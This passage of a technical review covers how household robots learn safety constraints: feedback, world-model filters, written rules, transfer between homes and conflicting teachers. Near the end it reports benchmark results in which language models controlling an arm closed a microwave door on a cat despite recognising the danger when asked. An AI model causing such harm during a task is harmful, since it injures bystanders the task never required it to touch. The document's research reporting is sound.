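In one test, a point had to cross a square to a goal while avoiding a trap. During training it started in the corner opposite the trap, so methods that used feedback only on real runs rarely got near the trap and learned nothing about it. When the point started beside the trap in the final test, agents trained by those methods failed 75% of the time. ReQueST's reward model recognised every unsafe state, and its agent never entered the trap. However, the conditions were very favourable, because a program with the true answers stood in for the person and the questions could cover any position in the square.

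*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) repeated the test with real people and a more complicated world. An agent had to collect three apples in a three-dimensional arena without falling off the edge. Twenty contractors spent a total of 160 hours exploring the arena to provide data for the model of the environment. Rating generated clips took another 10 hours. For each clip, a contractor drew a curve showing how good or bad each moment was.

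ReQueST led to 3 to 20 times fewer falls than standard reinforcement learning, which had more than 900 even in the best case. All the falls during ReQueST's training happened because the contractors made mistakes while exploring. The ReQueST agent collected only two of the three apples on average, while the standard agent collected all three.

Rahtz and colleagues then threw out every recording that contained a fall and repeated the process, including the human ratings. The agent was about as safe as before. This is the best evidence in this line of work that people can teach an agent to avoid a harm that appears nowhere in its data. But contractors could see the edge and give clips lower ratings as the agent approached it. Rahtz and colleagues acknowledge that the method relies partly on such near misses, and that some tasks have none. Their example is a robot holding a porcelain cup high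 above a stone floor, where the change from safe to unsafe is almost instant.

The time required is also hard to predict for a home. The 160 hours covered one small arena, and Rahtz and colleagues say they can't tell how that number would change for a task like loading a dishwasher. ReQueST also learns a penalty rather than a safety constraint, although the "unsafe" labels in the original version could be used to train a constraint.

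### Practising inside a world model

A learned model of the environment can also show which situations are already beyond rescue. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, use a world model that compresses camera images into a long list of numbers, called the latent state, and predicts how this list changes after each action. People label the recorded images that show a failure. From these labels a classifier learns a function ℓ that is negative in a failure and positive otherwise. Another network then practises inside the world model and learns a value *V* for each latent state *z*:

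$$V(z)=\min\big\{\ell(z),\ \max_a V(z')\big\}$$

where *z*′ is the state that the model predicts after action *a*. *V* is negative if a failure has happened or if every action leads to one. The states with negative *V* therefore form a backward reachable tube, worked out from images without equations of motion.

Suppose a robot is holding an open bag of sweets by its closed end. Just after a sharp upward yank, nothing has spilled, so ℓ is 1. But the sweets will fall out whatever the robot does next, so *V* is −1 in every state that can follow. *V* just after the yank is the smaller of these two values, −1. Before the yank, *V* was 1, because the robot could have held the bag steady and stayed in states where *V* is 1. If a proposed action would bring *V* below a small threshold, the safety filter switches to a safety policy, which chooses actions that keep *V* as high as possible.

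Nakamura and colleagues tested the filter on a real arm with an open bag of Skittles. They trained the world model on 1,300 runs: 1,000 of random movement, 150 in which someone picked up the bag carefully, and 150 in which someone spilled the sweets on purpose. They also trained a bad policy that lifted the bag by its closed end. Without the filter, this policy spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs, often losing most of the bag. With the filter, it spilled sweets in 4 of 15, and three of those spills were a single sweet. A good policy lost one sweet in 15 runs with or without the filter. The filter also stopped a human operator from yanking the bag but allowed gentler movements.

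In a simulated task, an arm had to lift a block from between two others, which it could touch and tilt but not topple. The filter cut the share of runs with a toppled block from 36% to 20% and raised the share of successful runs from 64% to 80%. In one recorded failure, *V* turned negative at step 14, when the blocks began to tip. The classifier detected a failure only at step 28, when they had fallen.

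These are good results for hazards that are hard to describe in equations, but a filter that still allows spills in about a quarter of runs isn't reliable enough for a robot handling hot coffee. Each new rule also requires retraining *V*. *AnySafe* (2025) removes the need to retrain by letting a user supply a picture of what the robot should avoid.

### Rules given in words

Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026), in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, train a single filter that takes its rule from a sentence, such as "avoid the milk box". They tested it in simulation only. In the table, the filter works from camera images, and the robot's ordinary controller ignores the rule:

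| Task and rule | Runs that obeyed the rule, without filter | With filter | Task success, without filter | With filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place a block, avoid named objects | 24% | 54% | 100% | 40% |
| Wipe a dirty patch, avoid named objects | 16% | 28% | 62% | 6% |
| Stack three blocks in a stated order | 0% | 80% | 0% | 52% |
| Stack four blocks in a stated order | 0% | 64% | 0% | 0% |

The filter responded to which object the rule named. When the controller drove the arm towards an object in the placing task, the arm hit it in 26% of runs if the rule named that object and in 74% if it didn't. With objects that were new to the filter, the rates were 52% and 60%, so there was little sign that it could follow a rule about an unfamiliar object. The filter did poorly in the wiping task, where it prevented few collisions and the arm left almost all the dirt.

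A filter that accepts any sentence as a rule also needs a way to decide whether the robot has broken that rule. Tabbara and colleagues considered using a vision-language model for this and tested eleven on 250 images of failures and 250 of safe states. The most accurate, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, recognised only 56.4% of the failures. Several others labelled almost everything safe. RoboBrain2.0-32B caught 85.6% of the failures but also wrongly flagged 64.4% of the safe images. The researchers therefore trained the filter on distances measured by the simulator, which are not available in a real kitchen.

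The image test may make these models look worse than they are. It counted any displacement of the named object as a failure, and a single moment doesn't always show where the object started. A robot could also give the judge a "before" picture. But a judge that misses nearly half of all failures would train the filter to treat many of them as safe.

### When the failure is missing from the data

Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that their filter can protect only against outcomes that the world model can predict, so the training data must include some unsafe behaviour. The effect of a gap in the data is hard to predict. When they trained a simulated car's world model on data without right turns, the filter became too cautious because it treated failure as unavoidable wherever only a right turn could prevent it.

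*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) gives an example of the more dangerous error. A simulated car had to avoid two areas, one of which it never entered in the training data. When the predicted path led into that area, the model's next image showed the car somewhere safe instead. Similarly, a world model trained without any breaking glass might predict that a dropped glass lands intact, and *V* would then rate dropping it as safe.

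The Skittles filter had a similar problem with unfamiliar objects. Nakamura and colleagues replayed a motion known to cause a spill, using bags or a background that were not in the training data. The filter prevented spills from green and purple Skittles bags, and from the usual red bag on a black cloth, but failed with bags of Classic and Peanut M&M's, which are stiffer and contain sweets of a different weight. The researchers suspect that the model recognised the M&M's bags as similar but wrongly predicted that they would move like the Skittles bags.

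One approach is to measure the model's uncertainty. Seo and colleagues train several networks to make the same predictions. The networks tend to disagree where training data are scarce. Their filter, UNISafe, treats strong disagreement as a failure, so the robot keeps away from states whose outcome it cannot predict. It ignores randomness that all the networks expect, such as the sloshing of a drink. Seo and colleagues set the threshold by measuring disagreement on recordings held back from training and choosing a level that most familiar movements stay below. They report that UNISafe prevented failures in simulation and on a real arm, including when a person played Jenga by remote control, even though most of the ways the tower could fall were missing from the training data.

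Networks trained on the same data can also make the same wrong prediction. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) added a slippery patch that made a simulated car go 50% faster than in training. The networks' predictions still agreed, so UNISafe did not react and the car crashed. If a kitchen robot's data contained only plastic cups, all its networks might predict that a dropped wine glass will bounce.

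Cao and Bansal instead compare each prediction with what the cameras then show. The filter uses the lowest *V* among all states within a radius *q* of the predicted state ẑ:

$$\bar V(\hat z)=\min_{\|z-\hat z\|\le q}V(z)$$

The radius grows, up to a fixed maximum, when recent predictions have been wrong and shrinks when they have been right. On the slippery patch, prediction errors rose as soon as the car sped up, and the filter steered the car clear of the obstacle.

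They also ran 480 trials on a real arm that used a dustpan to throw a tomato into a bin. Under familiar conditions, all the filters rescued many throws that would otherwise have missed. When the world model received delayed images, the next best filter rescued 50% fewer throws than their filter. UNISafe did well when the arm suddenly jerked the dustpan, because it detected that the movement was unfamiliar. In a simulated task beside a vase, under changed conditions, UNISafe had even fewer failures than their filter but often stalled.

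The new method has only a weak statistical guarantee, which limits how often the prediction error exceeds the radius. With the settings for the tomato test, there is at least a 75% probability that this happens in no more than about 45% of the steps of a very long run. Those steps could include the ones just before an accident. Cao and Bansal describe their method as reactive and say it gives no formal guarantee of safety.

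A reactive method also can prevent harm only if its predictions go wrong before the harm occurs. On a slippery floor, prediction errors appear before the robot crashes. But a dropped glass falls exactly as a plastic cup does until it hits the floor, so the first error comes when the glass breaks.

### Cheap accidents

The remaining option is to cause some harmless accidents. The 150 deliberate Skittles spills did no lasting damage, and Cao and Bansal trained their tomato filter on 150 failed throws. Rahtz and colleagues suggest practising drops with cheap plastic cups, in the hope that the model will generalise to cases where an accident would do more harm. They did not test this, and the failure with M&M's shows that a small change in an object's behaviour can make a filter fail.

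An engineer can make the substitution more reliable by labelling an earlier event as the failure. If a cup slipping out of the gripper counts as a failure, the model only has to predict the slip, which a plastic cup of the same shape, weight and surface would show just as well as a breakable one. The robot will then take some needless care with cups that really are plastic.

Cold water can stand in for coffee because it sloshes in much the same way. But spilling water won't teach the robot that coffee scalds, so that part of the rule has to come from a person or an injury record. Harm to people is the hardest to reproduce with a safe substitute. A crash-test dummy could stand in for a toddler and record how hard the robot's arm hits it, but it wouldn't reach for the mug or run into the robot's path.

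## Which features let a constraint carry over to a new home

A robot learns most of its rules in one place. If its owner moves house, or the manufacturer copies the rules to another customer's robot, the laptop will be on a different table and may be a different laptop. For a rule to protect it there, three claims have to hold:

- The rule is true in the new home, meaning that breaking it would do harm there.
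- The robot recognises when the rule applies.
- The robot can obey it, with its own arm and in the space available.

Each claim can fail while the other two hold. The robot might keep its mug away from a bare patch of table because a laptop stood there in the old home. It might fail to recognize a laptop half hidden by a newspaper and carry coffee over it. Or it might detect the laptop but have no path that avoids passing over it.

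### Four ways to store one push

Suppose an owner pushes the arm aside as it carries coffee over a laptop. The robot could store the lesson in at least four forms:

| Form | Example | What the robot must perceive in a new home | What happens if perception fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map coordinates | "Keep out of the box around x = 1.2 m, y = 0.4 m" | Its own position on a matching map | It guards the wrong place |
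| Distance to an object | "Keep the mug 30 cm from the laptop" | The laptop and where it lies | A missed laptop is unprotected, and a chopping board mistaken for one causes a detour |
| Relation | "No open liquid above electronics" | What is in the container, whether it is open, and what lies below | One missed property switches the rule off |
| Sentence | "Don't carry drinks over things they would ruin" | All of that, and what a spill would ruin | A model that misreads the scene or the words drops the rule or stretches it |

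Constraints defined by coordinates need the least perception but carry over worst. Many of the constraints in the experiments on demonstrations are of this kind, including the simulated ant's position limit and the walls of its maze. The same coordinates are meaningless in another home, where the map may start from a different corner. Even in the first home, a constraint based on a laptop's coordinates fails once someone moves the laptop.

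A rule based on distance from the laptop applies wherever the laptop is. However, it doesn't protect a phone, and it makes the robot take a detour even when the mug is empty. A rule against carrying open containers of liquid above electronics covers the phone and a bowl of soup, and lets the empty mug through, but it requires much more from the robot's perception. The robot has to judge whether the container is open, whether it holds liquid, whether the object on the table is electronic and whether the container will pass above it. If it gets each of these right 95% of the time, and the errors are independent, it recognises only about 81% of the dangerous cases.

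A constraint written as a sentence is interpreted by a model in the new home, so it can protect objects nobody thought to list, such as a passport. Santos and colleagues gave a real wheeled robot the rule "Avoid the dog toys and the laundry", and their system found both with its camera and avoided them. Loose wording such as "exercise station" can still make a rule too broad.

The push supports all four forms equally well. The broader forms add an assumption about why the person pushed, and that assumption can be false elsewhere. For example, a waterproof phone doesn't need protection from coffee, and some households have different rules about the same objects. The designer therefore decides how far to generalise by choosing a form, and one push can't show whether that choice was right.

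### Teaching a feature that the robot lacks

Every form except coordinates needs suitable features. The simplest way is for an engineer to choose them by hand, as in most studies of corrections. Anyone can read the resulting rules, but the engineer has to guess what every household will care about.

Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2020), in *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, let a person teach a missing feature directly. Their method works like this:

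1. After a push, the robot estimates how well its known features explain it. If they explain it badly, the robot asks for help.
2. The person gives a few *feature traces*. For the laptop, they place the robot's hand above it and move the hand away until the distance feels comfortable, then repeat this from other heights and in other directions.
3. A neural network learns a number between 0 and 1 for each state. Training pushes the number down along each trace, and makes all the starting points similar and all the end points similar.
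4. The robot adds the new feature with a weight of zero, goes back to the original push and updates its weights.

A few traces provide a lot of data because every pair of states along a trace gives a comparison. In one experiment, traces averaged 39 states. A trace of that length contains 741 pairs, so ten give 7,410 comparisons, plus 90 that match up the starts and ends.

On a real seven-joint arm, most of the six learned features closely resembled the true ones. In one test, the researchers moved the laptop to positions absent from the training traces, and for this test they collected 40 traces instead of the usual 20. The network's inputs were the raw positions of the robot's joints and the objects, so it had to learn that only the distance between hand and laptop mattered. Rewards built on the learned features were also more accurate across the arm's whole reach than rewards learned from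 demonstrations alone. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022), a longer version of the work, extends the method to robots that learn every feature first and then the reward.

Twelve people without experience of the method then taught three features in a simulator, and their features were much closer to an expert's than to random ones. But the participants all had technical backgrounds, and the researchers had told them what to teach. Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues also warn that people may find it cumbersome to teach discontinuous features such as constraints. A trace shows danger fading gradually with distance, so someone still has to choose the cut-off that a safety constraint needs.

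Moving the arm can also teach the wrong feature. If a cup stands beside the laptop, a trace that leads away from one also leads away from the other. Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026), in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, suggest moving the laptop instead and leaving the robot's motion unchanged. If the motion then becomes acceptable, the laptop must be the reason.

They compared the 2020 method with models that describe each object relative to the robot's hand. The one that did best when objects were moved uses the hand's position relative to the object, the distance between them, the object's type, properties such as "open" or "fragile", and the properties of whatever the robot is carrying. Shifting the laptop 10 centimetres left gives this model the same inputs as shifting the hand 10 centimetres right.

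No model learned the right rule from arm movements when the cup was beside the laptop. When the researchers moved the laptop, the relative model learned something close to the right rule, but the 2020 method did not. In another test, the robot had to avoid the laptop only when carrying an open cup. The 2020 method has no input for whether a cup is open, so it learned the same rule for open and closed cups. Two models that represent the scene as a network of objects had almost no error for the closed cup.

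These results support storing relations, but Ngui and colleagues produced all the traces themselves and entered the object properties by hand. A robot in a new home would have to detect those properties itself, such as whether the cup is open.

### Finding points on objects

Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Keypoint Constraints from Visual Demonstrations for Safe Motion Planning*, get their features from video. A *keypoint* is a spot on an object that software can follow from frame to frame, such as a point on the rim of a mug. Their method, Keypoint Constraint Learning, has six steps:

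1. Pretrained vision models outline the objects in the first frame, choose distinctive points on them and track these through the video. A depth camera supplies their positions in space.
2. A neural network learns how the points move in response to the robot's commands.
3. The computer lists possible constraints. Each one either keeps a point some minimum distance from the centre of an object, or keeps the line between two points close to a given direction.
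4. It solves the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker conditions for the limits that best explain the demonstration, assuming that the demonstrator avoids unnecessary movement.
5. It discards constraints that the demonstration never touches, and those that it could loosen without making the explanation worse.
6. A planner enforces the rest, with an extra margin for errors in the predicted motion.

For a point at position *p* and an object centred at *c*, the two kinds of constraint are

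$$\rho-\|p-c\|^2\le 0\qquad\text{and}\qquad \sigma-\left(\frac{v\cdot e}{\|v\|}\right)^2\le 0$$

where *v* is the line between two points on the mug and *e* is a fixed direction, here straight up. A clearance of 30 centimetres gives ρ = 0.09 square metres. If *v* runs along the mug's axis, a tilt limit of 30 degrees gives σ = 0.75, the square of the cosine of 30 degrees.

In 1,000 simulated trials, an arm using the learned constraints carried a cup past an obstacle and always reached the goal safely. Two comparison methods avoided the obstacle about 97% of the time but kept the demonstrated clearance in only about 64% of trials. On real robots, all 26 trials of five tasks succeeded, including two tasks learned from videos of people. That is encouraging, although 26 successes are compatible with a true failure rate as high as 11%.

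Missing points affected the learned clearance less than inaccurate points did. When the researchers deleted half of the observations from one demonstration and filled the gaps by interpolation, the clearance changed by less than a centimetre. Random errors of 5 centimetres in each coordinate led to an error of about 7 centimetres in the clearance.

The trials varied the objects' starting positions but, as far as the paper describes, not the objects or the room. A new object could cause trouble because the constraint uses the distance to the object's centre. Suppose the robot has learned to keep the mug 30 centimetres from the centre of a laptop 30 centimetres wide, which leaves a gap of 15 centimetres at the side. The same rule would let the mug reach the edge of a screen 60 centimetres wide lying flat on the table.

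The robot would also have to find the matching points on a mug it had never seen. Lips, Moletta and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Capabilities, Design Choices and Limitations of Keypoint Imitation Learning*, tested this for ordinary tasks, such as placing a mug on a tray, in a study with more than 2,000 real runs. A person marked three to six points on one picture of each kind of object, and a pretrained model found the corresponding points in later images. The table shows how often the robots succeeded, averaged over five tasks:

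| What the robot's policy received | Familiar conditions | Unseen objects | Changed scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw camera image | 74% | 56% | 10% |
| Object outlines and estimated depth | 80% | 74% | 66% |
| Keypoints matched in each image | 88% | 68% | 70% |
| Keypoints tracked over time | 76% | 74% | 74% |

The raw-image policy nearly always failed when the researchers added clutter or changed the colour of the table, while the others kept most of their performance. Outlines with depth did about as well as keypoints, so the benefit seems to come from describing objects separately from their background. The test covered object recognition but not safety constraints. The researchers also limited how far most objects could turn, because the pretrained models handled large rotations poorly.

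### Choosing among written rules

Pretrained models can also supply semantic information about a scene. *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation* (2024) describes a filter that builds a labelled three-dimensional map, then uses a language model to infer which relations between objects are unsafe, such as a cup of water above a laptop. The filter converts each unsafe relation into a limit on the arm's motion. This requires no demonstrations, but the robot gets only the constraints that the language model infers.

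A designer could instead give the robot a library of written rules, but the robot must then decide which ones apply. In *A Generalizable Approach to Safety-Aware Robotic Behavior Planning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) call their library the Constraint Space. It held 93 rules in their main test.

Their system first uses GPT-5.5 to describe the camera image in words, and adds the description to the task. A text encoder turns this query, and each rule, into a list of numbers. One small network then places every rule *i* at a point *x*, and another uses the query to draw a boundary, given by *w* and *b*. The signed distance from the boundary is

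$$d_i=\frac{x_i\cdot w+b}{\|w\|}$$

and the robot applies every rule for which *d* is positive. In a two-dimensional version, suppose a scene with a laptop gives *w* = (1, 0) and *b* = −1. A rule about liquids at the point (2, 1) has a distance of 1, so it applies. A rule about knives at (0.5, 3) has a distance of −0.5, so it doesn't.

The usual alternative is to pick the rules whose wording most resembles the request. This can select irrelevant rules, because a rule about keeping knives away from people resembles any request that mentions a knife, even if nobody else is in the room.

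Wu, Liu and colleagues trained the small networks on 50 tabletop scenes and tested them on 50 new ones, with three tasks in each:

| Result on 150 unseen queries | Learned boundary | Text similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Share of applicable rules found | 37.5% | 24.3% |
| Share of chosen rules that applied | 40.2% | 26.1% |
| Queries with exactly the right set | 2.7% | 0% |

The learned boundary was clearly better, but it still missed more than 60% of the rules that applied and got the whole set right for only 4 of the 150 queries. People had written the rules and marked which ones applied, so all of these errors came from failing to recognize which rules were relevant.

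A second model, the Safety Inspector, looks at the image, the chosen rules and the robot's proposed plan. If it judges the plan unsafe, it lists all the rules that should apply, and the robot plans again. After three failures, the robot calls a person. On 30 unseen scenes, the inspectors recovered about 98% of the missing rules.

This is far better than 37%, plausibly because the inspectors are much larger models and can look at a specific plan instead of predicting what might matter. However, the 98% counts only the missing rules that an inspector restored, not any unnecessary rules it added. When the inspectors correctly rejected a plan, their full correction matched the expected one in 35% to 67% of cases. Some mismatches may be harmless, because the correction includes a suggested plan as well as the rules.

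Wu, Liu and colleagues also tested whether the system improves with experience. It started without training on these scenes and went through five batches of ten, learning from the inspector's approved corrections after each batch:

| Scenes already seen | Applicable rules found | Chosen rules that applied | Final plans that people judged safe and complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 30% |
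| 10 | 20.5% | 53.3% | 40% |
| 20 | 46.2% | 40.0% | 20% |
| 30 | 43.6% | 48.6% | 20% |
| 40 | 23.1% | 60.0% | 50% |

The robot learned to choose some rules, but its plans didn't steadily improve. The plans were worst in the two batches where it found the most rules. Wu, Liu and colleagues attribute the unevenness to some batches being harder. With ten scenes per batch, the rise from 30% to 50% is only two scenes, which could easily be chance. A household robot would need a much longer record to show that it was learning to recognise hazards.

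### Writing new rules in 130 simulated homes

*Embodiment Meets Environment* (Wu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test across homes. Its caregiving robot feeds, bathes and grooms people, and prepares meals. The test covered 130 simulated homes, 30 of which had equipment such as hospital beds and patient lifts.

The robot gets new situation-specific rules in each home instead of carrying them over from the last one. It first builds a *scene graph*, a map of the people, the objects and its own parts, and how they relate to each other. A language model then uses the graph to write rules for the task, such as not blocking the television while feeding someone who is watching it. Each rule specifies a part of the robot, an object, a quantity to measure and a limit. Engineers define the most critical limits in advance, including a minimum distance from people. The controller always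 enforces these limits, but relaxes the language model's rules when it has to.

Given a perfect scene graph, the language model found between 89% and 95% of the rules that human annotators considered valid, depending on the task. Between 86% and 91% of the rules it wrote were correct. The next table shows the share of time in which a simulated arm satisfied all the rules, in four of the eight situations tested:

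| Situation | Perfect perception | Robot's own perception | No situation-specific rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeding someone who is watching television | 100% | 96.1% | 34.8% |
| Feeding someone at a shared meal | 95.2% | 90.0% | 35.8% |
| Cooking with a caregiver present | 89.1% | 82.8% | 30.7% |
| Bathing someone in bed | 73.5% | 65.9% | 41.6% |

Averaged over all eight situations, the robot satisfied the rules 84% of the time with its own perception and 92% with perfect perception, so perception errors account for about half of the shortfall. The rest must come from wrong rules or from an arm that couldn't follow them. Wu, Tong and colleagues give their range as 82.8% to 96.1%, which leaves out both bathing situations, where the robot works closest to a person's body.

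The same system did worse on other arms. Two arms with more restricted movement satisfied the rules only about 55% of the time, and a bulkier arm had trouble keeping out of the user's view. A robot could be unable to obey a rule even when the rule was correct and the system had recognised it. A change in braking or turning ability can cause similar problems.

Replacing the scene graph with a plain-text description of the home also reduced performance considerably. The filter from *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation*, which Wu, Tong and colleagues used for comparison, often failed to account for people. In one kind of failure, it restricted a knife's angle without considering where the person was, and the blade ended up pointing at them. The filter also imposed unnecessary limits, and the robot often stopped when it reached one.

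### Knowing about a danger and moving accordingly

A robot can also recognise a hazard but fail to adjust its movement. Bae, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Obstacle-Conditioned Safety in Household Robot Navigation*, tested this in 625 scenarios across five simulated kitchen layouts. A wheeled robot drove past one of 18 obstacles, such as a baby, a vase or a rubbish bin. They kept the route and the obstacle's position the same and changed only the type of obstacle.

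Each robot's score measures how consistently it kept further away from more vulnerable obstacles and moved more slowly and smoothly around them. A score of 1 means the robot always did this, 0 means the type of obstacle made no consistent difference, and −1 means it always did the reverse.

When the researchers asked Qwen3.5-9B only for a suitable clearance and speed, it scored 0.98. In the ordinary setup, where the model wrote a whole program to drive the robot, the numbers in its programs scored 0.45 and the robot's actual motion scored 0.38.

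Asking for the numbers separately raised their score back to 0.97, but the motion score barely improved, to 0.39. The program applied a lower speed only inside a zone around the obstacle, and in every run the required clearance kept the robot outside that zone. For example, if the centre of the robot has to stay 80 centimetres from a child and the slow zone reaches only 60 centimetres, the robot passes at full speed. When the model chose the clearance first and then fitted the slow zone to it, the lower speed took effect in 59% of runs and the motion score rose to 0.58.

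Bae and colleagues tested fairly small models that could run on a robot. *Look Before You Jump In* (Chang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap in the strongest public models. Its benchmark has 91 simulated household scenes in which carrying out the instruction would do harm, such as closing a microwave while a cat is in the path of the door. When asked directly, ten of the twelve models judged more than 87% of the instructions risky. When the same models controlled an arm, with a prompt that didn't mention safety, only two of the twelve refused in more than 70% of runs. GPT-6 Astra identified the danger to the cat when asked, but when it controlled the arm, it planned to avoid the cat, then closed the door and hit the cat.

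In about half of the harmful runs, the model never mentioned the hazard or the victim. So part of the problem is still recognizing danger, because a model that can spot a hazard when asked may not look for one while it works. A separate safety filter could ask about hazards before every action, but a correct answer would still have to change what the robot does.

Chang and colleagues also tested models that output arm movements directly. These models did little harm only because they could rarely do the tasks. Extra training on harmless demonstrations made them better at the tasks but also more harmful. A low accident rate in a new home may therefore mean only that the robot can't do much there yet.

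### From one real home to another

No study appears to have learned a constraint from demonstrations in one real home and tested it in another. The tests that cover many homes or kitchen layouts use simulators, and their rules come from engineers or language models. Constraints learned from demonstrations have not been transferred nearly as far. Cho and colleagues probably came closest. Their learned rules outperformed those of the comparison methods in new simulated environments, but their test on a real arm with a tilted hole was only qualitative.

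These studies also provide little evidence about whether a rule still holds in a new setting. Researchers usually decide what counts as safe there, so the tests mainly measure whether the robot recognises and obeys rules already known to be right. In a real home, a resident would have to judge whether the robot's rule about laptops made sense.

A direct test could take demonstrations from one home and store the learned constraint in all four forms. In the second home, the residents would judge each rule, the robot would log when it classified the rule as applicable, and sensors would record whether its motion complied. To test whether the robot correctly identifies when a rule applies, Tsai and colleagues propose paired runs that, like contrast sets, differ only in the dangerous relationship. In the mug example, the robot could carry a mug of water past a laptop in one run and an empty mug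 along the same route past the same laptop in the next.

Reporting the three results separately would be important. If each claim held 90% of the time, independently of the others, the rule would work about 73% of the time, but an engineer couldn't tell from that figure alone whether to rewrite the rule, improve the camera or fit a different arm.

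## When the people who teach a robot follow different rules

Most methods for learning constraints from demonstrations assume that every demonstrator obeys the same constraint. This is often false in a shared home, where combining the residents' data can cause the robot to miss rules that individual residents always follow.

### What pooling keeps

Suppose Maya and Tom teach their robot by steering it through chores. Neither ever has it carry a drink over the laptop. Maya never takes it into the nursery, though Tom does, and Tom never lets it open the medicine drawer, though Maya has it do so.

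Many methods, including Scobee and Sastry's, treat every demonstrated state as permitted. Once the runs are pooled, Tom's visits rule out a ban on the nursery and Maya's runs rule out a ban on the drawer. If *C* is the set of things each person avoids, the most that can survive is

$$C_{\text{pooled}}=C_{\text{Maya}}\cap C_{\text{Tom}}$$

which contains only the laptop. The robot may now take pills from the drawer and carry them into the nursery, a run that breaks a rule of both teachers.

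This problem gets worse with more teachers, because any one of them may break a rule that the others follow. If each of ten people independently follows a rule with probability 0.9, the chance that all ten follow it is only about 35%.

Pooling demonstrations works well when everyone obeys the same constraint. Kim, Swamy and colleagues assumed this when they used demonstrations of several tasks to remove wrongly inferred walls from a maze. But a demonstration that goes through the medicine drawer looks the same whether the robot was wrong to infer a ban or the demonstrator follows a different rule.

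*Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (Shah, Lisowska and colleagues, 2026) builds this pooling into its method. Only states that no demonstrator visited can become constraints, and the method treats any other differences between people as personal preferences. It would therefore treat Maya's avoidance of the nursery as a preference.

The method was tested on a small grid where one simulated expert preferred grass, another preferred rocks and both had to avoid water. It correctly marked water as forbidden, but also banned some harmless cells that neither expert had visited. Its error in the constraints was 0.027, compared with 0.25 for an earlier method. A version with only one type of expert had almost the same error, so sorting the experts into two types explains little of the improvement.

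### Averaging and taking the strictest rule

Other methods limit an average across runs. *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (2022) learns soft constraints of this kind but leaves demonstrations from several experts to future work. Suppose Tom and Maya record the same number of runs. Only Tom enters the nursery, in 40% of his runs, and only Maya opens the drawer, in 40% of hers. A limit fitted to the average would allow each action in 20% of runs, which is too lax for the person who objects to it and needlessly strict for the other.

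The robot could instead obey everybody's rules at once, by forbidding whatever either person avoids:

| | Maya's runs | Tom's runs | Pooled rule | Average | Strictest rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drink over the laptop | 0% | 0% | Forbidden | 0% | Forbidden |
| Entering the nursery | 0% | 40% | Permitted | 20% | Forbidden |
| Opening the drawer | 40% | 0% | Permitted | 20% | Forbidden |

Following the strictest rule respects both teachers' limits, but it can leave the robot no permitted way to do a task. If the baby has a fever, the robot can neither fetch the medicine nor deliver it, although Maya would allow it to fetch the medicine and Tom would allow it to deliver it.

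Mistakes also add up. If the constraint learned from each of ten people wrongly forbids a different 2% of the floor, the combined rule wrongly forbids 20%.

### What comparisons from unidentified people add up to

Pooling causes a different problem when a robot learns from people's comparisons. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) worked out what the usual method computes when the people making the comparisons differ and the data don't record who they are. They call such missing information *hidden context*.

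They prove that the learned scores rank the options by *Borda count*, a voting rule. An option's Borda count is the average probability that it beats the other options:

$$BC(a)=\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{b\in A}p(a,b)$$

Here *A* is the set of options, and *p*(*a*, *b*) is the share of comparisons between *a* and *b* in which people choose *a*. For an option compared with itself, *p*(*a*, *a*) is set to one half. The proof assumes that data is unlimited and that every pair of options is equally likely to come up.

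In a hypothetical house of ten people, a robot has to learn whether to wash the chopping board after cutting peanuts. Skipping the wash is worth 1 point to each of eight people and −100 points to each of the other two, who have a severe peanut allergy. Skipping has an average value of 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 100, or −19.2, compared with 0 for washing. But skipping wins 80% of the comparisons, so its Borda count is 0.65, compared with 0.35 for washing, and the robot learns to skip the wash.

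More comparisons won't fix this, because a comparison shows which option someone prefers but not how much is at stake for them. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the average value from such data. They also note that Borda count can reward dishonesty. A resident who wants the robot to use the hallway can lower the nursery route's score by ranking it last, even if it is their second choice.

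They address this by learning a range of scores for each option instead of a single one. A wide range can show that people disagree, and a cautious system can judge each option by the low end of its range. They tested this on language models trained to score chatbot answers from a mix of helpfulness and harmlessness ratings. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot, the standard model scored the harmful answer above the safe one 25% of the time. A cautious version did so 13% of the time and was nearly as good at judging helpfulness.

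For a robot shared by five people, the bottom 1% of the range would roughly match the view of the most worried resident. Using it protects the people with the allergy but brings back the problems of following the strictest rule.

### Learning a separate rule for each teacher

Qiao, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Modal Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning from a Mixture of Demonstrations*, try to work out which runs belong together and learn a constraint for each group. Their method starts with one simulated policy for each type of demonstrator, then repeats four steps:

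1. Run each policy, and train a network to estimate how likely each type is to visit any given state and take any given action there.
2. Assign each demonstration to the type most likely to have produced the whole run.
3. For each type, learn a constraint from its own demonstrations, using much the same likelihood as Anwar and colleagues.
4. Retrain each policy under its constraint, with a bonus for behaving like its own type and unlike the others.

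Using the whole run in step 2 matters because people behave alike most of the time. Maya's and Tom's runs may be identical until the nursery door. Small differences also add up. If each step of a 20-step run is 1.2 times as likely under Maya's habits as under Tom's, the whole run is about 38 times as likely under hers.

On small grids with two or three types of demonstrator, the method found the separate constraints, while methods that didn't sort the runs recovered only one. Qiao and colleagues then used simulated robots in pairs, one moving forwards and one backwards, with opposite limits on position. The table shows the share of runs that broke the true constraint, with one figure for each type:

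| Robot | One constraint for everybody | Separate constraints |
|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah | 100% / 50% | 0% / 0% |
| Ant | 0% / 67% | 0% / 0% |
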